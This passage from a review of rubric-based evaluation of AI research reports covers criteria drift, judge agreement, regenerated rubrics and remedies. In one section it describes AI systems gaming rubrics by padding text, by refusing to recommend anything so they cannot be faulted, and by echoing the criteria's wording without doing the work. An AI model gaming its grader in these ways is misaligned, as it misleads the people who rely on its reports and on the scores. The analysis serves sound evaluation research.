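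- **Regeneration:** another model writes the rubric from scratch. Its version has an item on recycling old batteries but nothing on the price of new ones.
- **Gaming:** the rubric and the judge stay the same, but developers train a report-writing system to get high grades. It learns to write "This analysis accounts for the cost of replacing the batteries" without adding any cost to the calculation.

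Revising, reinterpreting or regenerating the criteria can change a report's grade even if nobody has edited the report. Gaming the criteria doesn't change old grades, but it makes a pass on a new report weaker evidence that the author worked out the cost.

### Graders who revise their criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the revision of criteria. The paper also presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for checking a language model's answers and generates several automatic checks for each criterion. The user marks some answers as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

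Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. Most of them checked answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted new criteria when they saw a new type of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require this only of most entities. One of these two also twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

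Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade answers but work out their criteria by grading. Some revisions resolve an ambiguity. For instance, participants disagreed about whether a rule against hashtags meant leaving out Nike when a tweet mentioned "#Nike", or only dropping the symbol. Changing "all" to "most" in a criterion is more worrying, because it may lower the standard to fit what the model produces. Revising the bus rubric to pass the leasing report corrects an oversight, but dropping the battery criterion because most reports fail it would hide a common fault.

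Both kinds of revision make earlier grades incomparable with later ones. Suppose that, for each of two systems, 40% of reports would pass the strict battery criterion and 70% would pass a looser one. If a grader reads one system's reports before the change and the other's after it, the second system scores 30 percentage points higher on this criterion without being any better.

The study was small, and the participants had little time for several rounds of revision. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the answers they saw, but didn't test this. They also cite earlier research on teachers, who often update their rubrics as they discover common errors.

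Two later results support the idea that reading answers leads to better criteria. Shen and colleagues got gains from sample answers, and the experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues preferred pooled rubrics. But neither study observed people changing their own standards.

### A new judge for the same criteria

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests both how consistent a judge is with itself and how well different judges agree. Its benchmark has 284 software-engineering tasks, and a language model checks the work against yes-or-no criteria written by experts. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 items.

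| Comparison | Items | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with itself | 510 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with people | 200 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 with people | 200 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with people | 200 | 0.78 |
| Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one another | 1,306 | 0.74–0.84 |

The 99.2% shows that the judge is repeatable, but not that its verdicts are valid, since a judge that passed every item would also be perfectly repeatable. The comparison with people is better evidence of validity, though the 0.88 may be slightly too high because Raghavendra and colleagues used Opus 4.5 as the judge for the whole benchmark after it had the best agreement of the three models on these same 200 items, and because some of the answers in the comparison were its own.

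The last row suggests how much could change with a new judge. If passes and fails were equally common, these kappas would mean that two judges gave different verdicts on 8% to 13% of items. To pass, an answer to one of the benchmark's questions about a codebase must meet every criterion, about ten on average, so a single changed verdict can change the result. These three judges come from different companies, and successive versions of one model may agree more closely. In *CompareDR*, replacing GPT-5.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro reordered the leading systems.

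More explicit rubrics leave less room for reinterpretation. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tell their judge that different spellings of a dataset's name count as the same dataset, and that a wrong dataset should lose points in only one section. The battery criterion could likewise specify that a lease covering the batteries is enough to meet it, but mentioning battery wear is not. But this makes the rubric longer, and in the essay experiments longer guidelines often made trait scores less accurate.

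### A rubric from another model

GER-Eval, a 2026 study by Clemencia Siro and two colleagues, examined language models that both design and apply rubrics. According to Chen and colleagues, the results were consistent within one model but fragmented across models. A benchmark that always uses the same model could therefore look stable even though its criteria reflect that model's tendencies.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and criteria for *DRBench Pro*, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first on it. To test the effect of changing the model that builds the benchmark, Huang, Yan and colleagues rebuilt the trees, questions and criteria with Kimi K2.6, starting from the same Wikipedia articles, and compared four systems on ten cases.

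| System | Score, original | Score, rebuilt | Average rank, original | Average rank, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Claude stayed ahead, but its lead over Grok fell from 5.6 to 2.6 points. Lower scores overall could shrink the gaps by themselves, so Huang, Yan and colleagues also divided each gap by the standard deviation of the four scores on that case. Claude's lead over Grok still fell, from 0.87 to 0.34 standard deviations, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 1.55 to 0.81.

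This is what we would expect if Claude models did better on tests that a Claude model had built. But there were only ten cases, and the average ranks of Claude and Grok on the rebuilt test are almost equal. The questions changed as well as the criteria, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the criteria. The clearest result is the drop of 12 to 18 points in every system's score. Comparing a score on the original test with one on the rebuilt test would therefore suggest a large decline in quality that may not have happened.

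Keeping the answers fixed and changing only the rubric would be cleaner. *GenRubric* (2026) does this for 700 questions about health, finance, law and general research. It ranks the same answers with a generated rubric and an expert's rubric, then compares the two rankings. A benchmark's maintainers could compare an old rubric with its replacement in the same way, but similar rankings wouldn't prove that the rubrics measure the same thing.

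### Systems trained on a rubric

A rubric can also guide training. A judge scores a system's answers against the criteria, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe three ways a system can exploit this:

- It writes at length to appear complete. In the bus example, it might add pages about batteries that contain no cost estimate.
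- It meets one criterion at the expense of another. It might refuse to recommend anything, so that nobody can call its conclusion overconfident.
- It repeats the rubric's words without doing the work, as in the sentence about battery costs above.

The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. Shan and Shao treat the harm from training too hard on an imperfect score as established. Their main example with written criteria is Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback based on written principles. Too much of this training produced stock phrases and overly harsh replies. But they present their account of how systems exploit a rubric's wording as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding.

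The planted-fault experiments showed that judges can reward padding and extra headings, but not that training teaches systems to use them. The study of replicated figures by Falck and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because experts checked attempts by the researchers' own system that the judge had rated highly. The experts' disagreements with the judge could be due to gaming, ordinary judging errors or differences of taste.

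A more direct test would have people check a sample of reports at several points during training. If the share of reports the judge passed on the battery criterion rose from 40% to 90%, but people found a real cost estimate in only half of the later reports, most of the increase would come from changes in wording.

One defence is to make criteria more specific as training goes on. In EvoLM, a system Shan and Shao describe, "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became a criterion that states the correct answer and how to derive it. The new criterion is much harder to satisfy with empty words. But research questions have no such answer, and a very specific criterion may penalise a good report that takes another approach.

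### A proposed measure of drift

Shan and Shao also propose a way to measure drift. A judge scores a fixed set of answers on one criterion at the start and again later, and

drift = 1 − correlation between the first scores and the later scores.

If the scores rank the answers in the same order both times, a rank correlation gives a drift of 0. Suppose a judge passes eight of ten bus reports on the battery criterion, and its replacement passes only five, all from those eight. The correlation is 0.5, so the drift is also 0.5. Shan and Shao say the measure still needs empirical validation.

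This measure of drift is based on correlation, so it doesn't detect a uniform change. If a new judge lowered every score by one point out of five, the drift would be 0 even though every report had a worse grade. Random variation can also look like drift, so the measure needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same judge.

More seriously, the measure can't detect gaming. Shan and Shao list three causes of drift: the system being trained starts to write different kinds of answers, it learns to exploit the criteria, or the judge changes. Only a changed judge can affect the scores of a fixed set of answers. If the judge stays the same, the measure will remain near 0 even if the system learns to exploit the criteria very well. Shan and Shao recommend other checks for gaming, such as looking for a growing gap between rubric scores and human preferences.

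### Practices that flatter agreement

A developer can raise a rubric's agreement with people by rewording it until it matches their scores. If the developer then reports agreement on the same scores, the figure will be too high. For example, if 20 versions of a rubric each agree with people 75% of the time in the long run, each version's result on a test of 80 reports will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 results will be about 84% on average, although the version that produced it is no better than the rest. Similar versions make similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

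*GrowLoop* (2026), a method for evaluating conversations, reports that one judge agreed with experts on 86.0% of 200 responses and another on 83.6%. The expert labels for these responses helped to shape the rubric, so agreement on new responses could be lower. The paper also concludes that the rubric transfers reliably between models, but similar agreement with experts doesn't show this. The two judges may make different mistakes, and could disagree with each other on up to 30% of the responses.

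The remedy is to test the final wording on human scores that nobody used while revising it. This requires more labelled reports, and the developer has to leave the wording unchanged after seeing the result.

Agreement also rises if the developer keeps only the criteria judges agree on. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected reports from ten AI systems on 104 financial questions and had language models turn them into yes-or-no criteria. Three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) applied each criterion to all ten reports on its question, and two filters then removed most of the criteria.

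| Stage | Criteria left | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 14,450 | 100% |
| Judges unanimous on all ten reports | 3,687 | 25.5% |
| At least one report passes and one fails | 2,600 | 18.0% |

To check the model judges, three experienced financial analysts gave verdicts on a sample of 4,052 items, each pairing a criterion with a report. The 98.67% agreement highlighted in the paper's abstract covers only the 2,867 items on which verdicts were unanimous within each group. On the full sample, the majority verdicts of the analysts and the models matched 90.4% of the time, which implies that they matched only about 70% of the time on items where at least one group was split.

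The 90.4% is still a good result, and a model agreed with an analyst slightly more often than two analysts agreed with each other (84.8% against 81.1%). The judges' disagreements are also informative, because the analysts were split in 60% of the cases where the models were split. The final ranking hardly changed when Luan and colleagues left out any one judge.

But the filters affect what the benchmark measures. The judges were unanimous on about 85% of the sampled items, but only a quarter of the criteria survived, because disagreement on just one report out of ten removes a criterion. The battery criterion might well be removed, since judges could disagree about a report that mentions battery wear but gives no price. When one model graded the same reports three times, its verdicts changed most often on criteria about insight (10.0%) and least often on criteria about following instructions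 (6.9%), so the filter probably removes more of the criteria about insight.

The three judges can also all agree and be wrong. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct. And because the criteria came from the reports, a point that every report missed was unlikely to become a criterion. Of the 3,687 criteria with unanimous verdicts, 1,056 were passed by all ten reports and only 31 were failed by all ten. The second filter then removed those 31, which may have included some of the most useful criteria for finding what every system still lacks.

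### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to fix the criteria, the weights, the judge model and its instructions, and to number each version. Wu and colleagues fixed the criteria for *CompareDR*. Fixing the criteria prevents revision and regeneration, and keeping the same version of the judge, as Raghavendra and colleagues advise, prevents reinterpretation. However, companies sometimes replace the models behind their services, so a grader who needs the same judge for years is safer with a model they can download and keep.

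A frozen rubric also keeps its mistakes. If it requires a battery price, the leasing report will fail until someone issues a new version. Graders can avoid some of these mistakes by reading a varied sample of reports before they freeze the rubric. One participant in the EvalGen study thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. The reports in this sample shouldn't then be part of the test. A fixed public rubric is also easy to game, and Raghavendra and colleagues warn that future models may overfit to the vocabulary of their rubric.

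Software can help keep the records, but it can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, can store a judge's responses for reuse, which saves money. A repeatability test has to bypass the stored responses, or the second run will return the verdicts from the first.

To measure how a change in the standard affects grades, the grader can keep a fixed set of anchor reports and grade them under both the old and the new standard at every change. Suppose 20 anchor reports average 70 points with the old judge and 64 with the new one, and the differences between each report's two grades have a standard deviation of 8 points. The average drop is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 10. Adding 6 points to each new grade would make the averages comparable, but with only 20 anchors the correction is very uncertain.

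A single correction also assumes that the new judge is stricter with every report. If it is stricter only with reports that omit a battery price, adding 6 points to every grade also raises the grades of reports that never lost any points. Comparing verdicts criterion by criterion would reveal this. Anchors become outdated as reports improve or take new approaches, but replacing them breaks the link with older grades. They also have to stay out of training data, and they can't reveal tricks that systems learned after the anchors were written.

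The third remedy is to let people correct verdicts and log each change with the old verdict, the new one, the reason and the date. The *DeepFact* audits do something similar. This suits labels about facts, which can be wrong or become outdated. However, scores from different versions aren't comparable until someone recalculates the older ones. A system that can propose corrections may also gain an advantage over one that can't. Errors that nobody disputes also stay uncorrected.

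If the old reports still exist, the grader can regrade all of them under the new standard. This makes the scores comparable again without relying on a few anchors, but it can be expensive with a protocol as demanding as *CompareDR*'s. Regrading also doesn't prevent gaming, because the same judge will probably give credit to the same empty sentence again. Someone has to read a sample of the new reports and check the calculations to find out whether they really account for the cost of the batteries.
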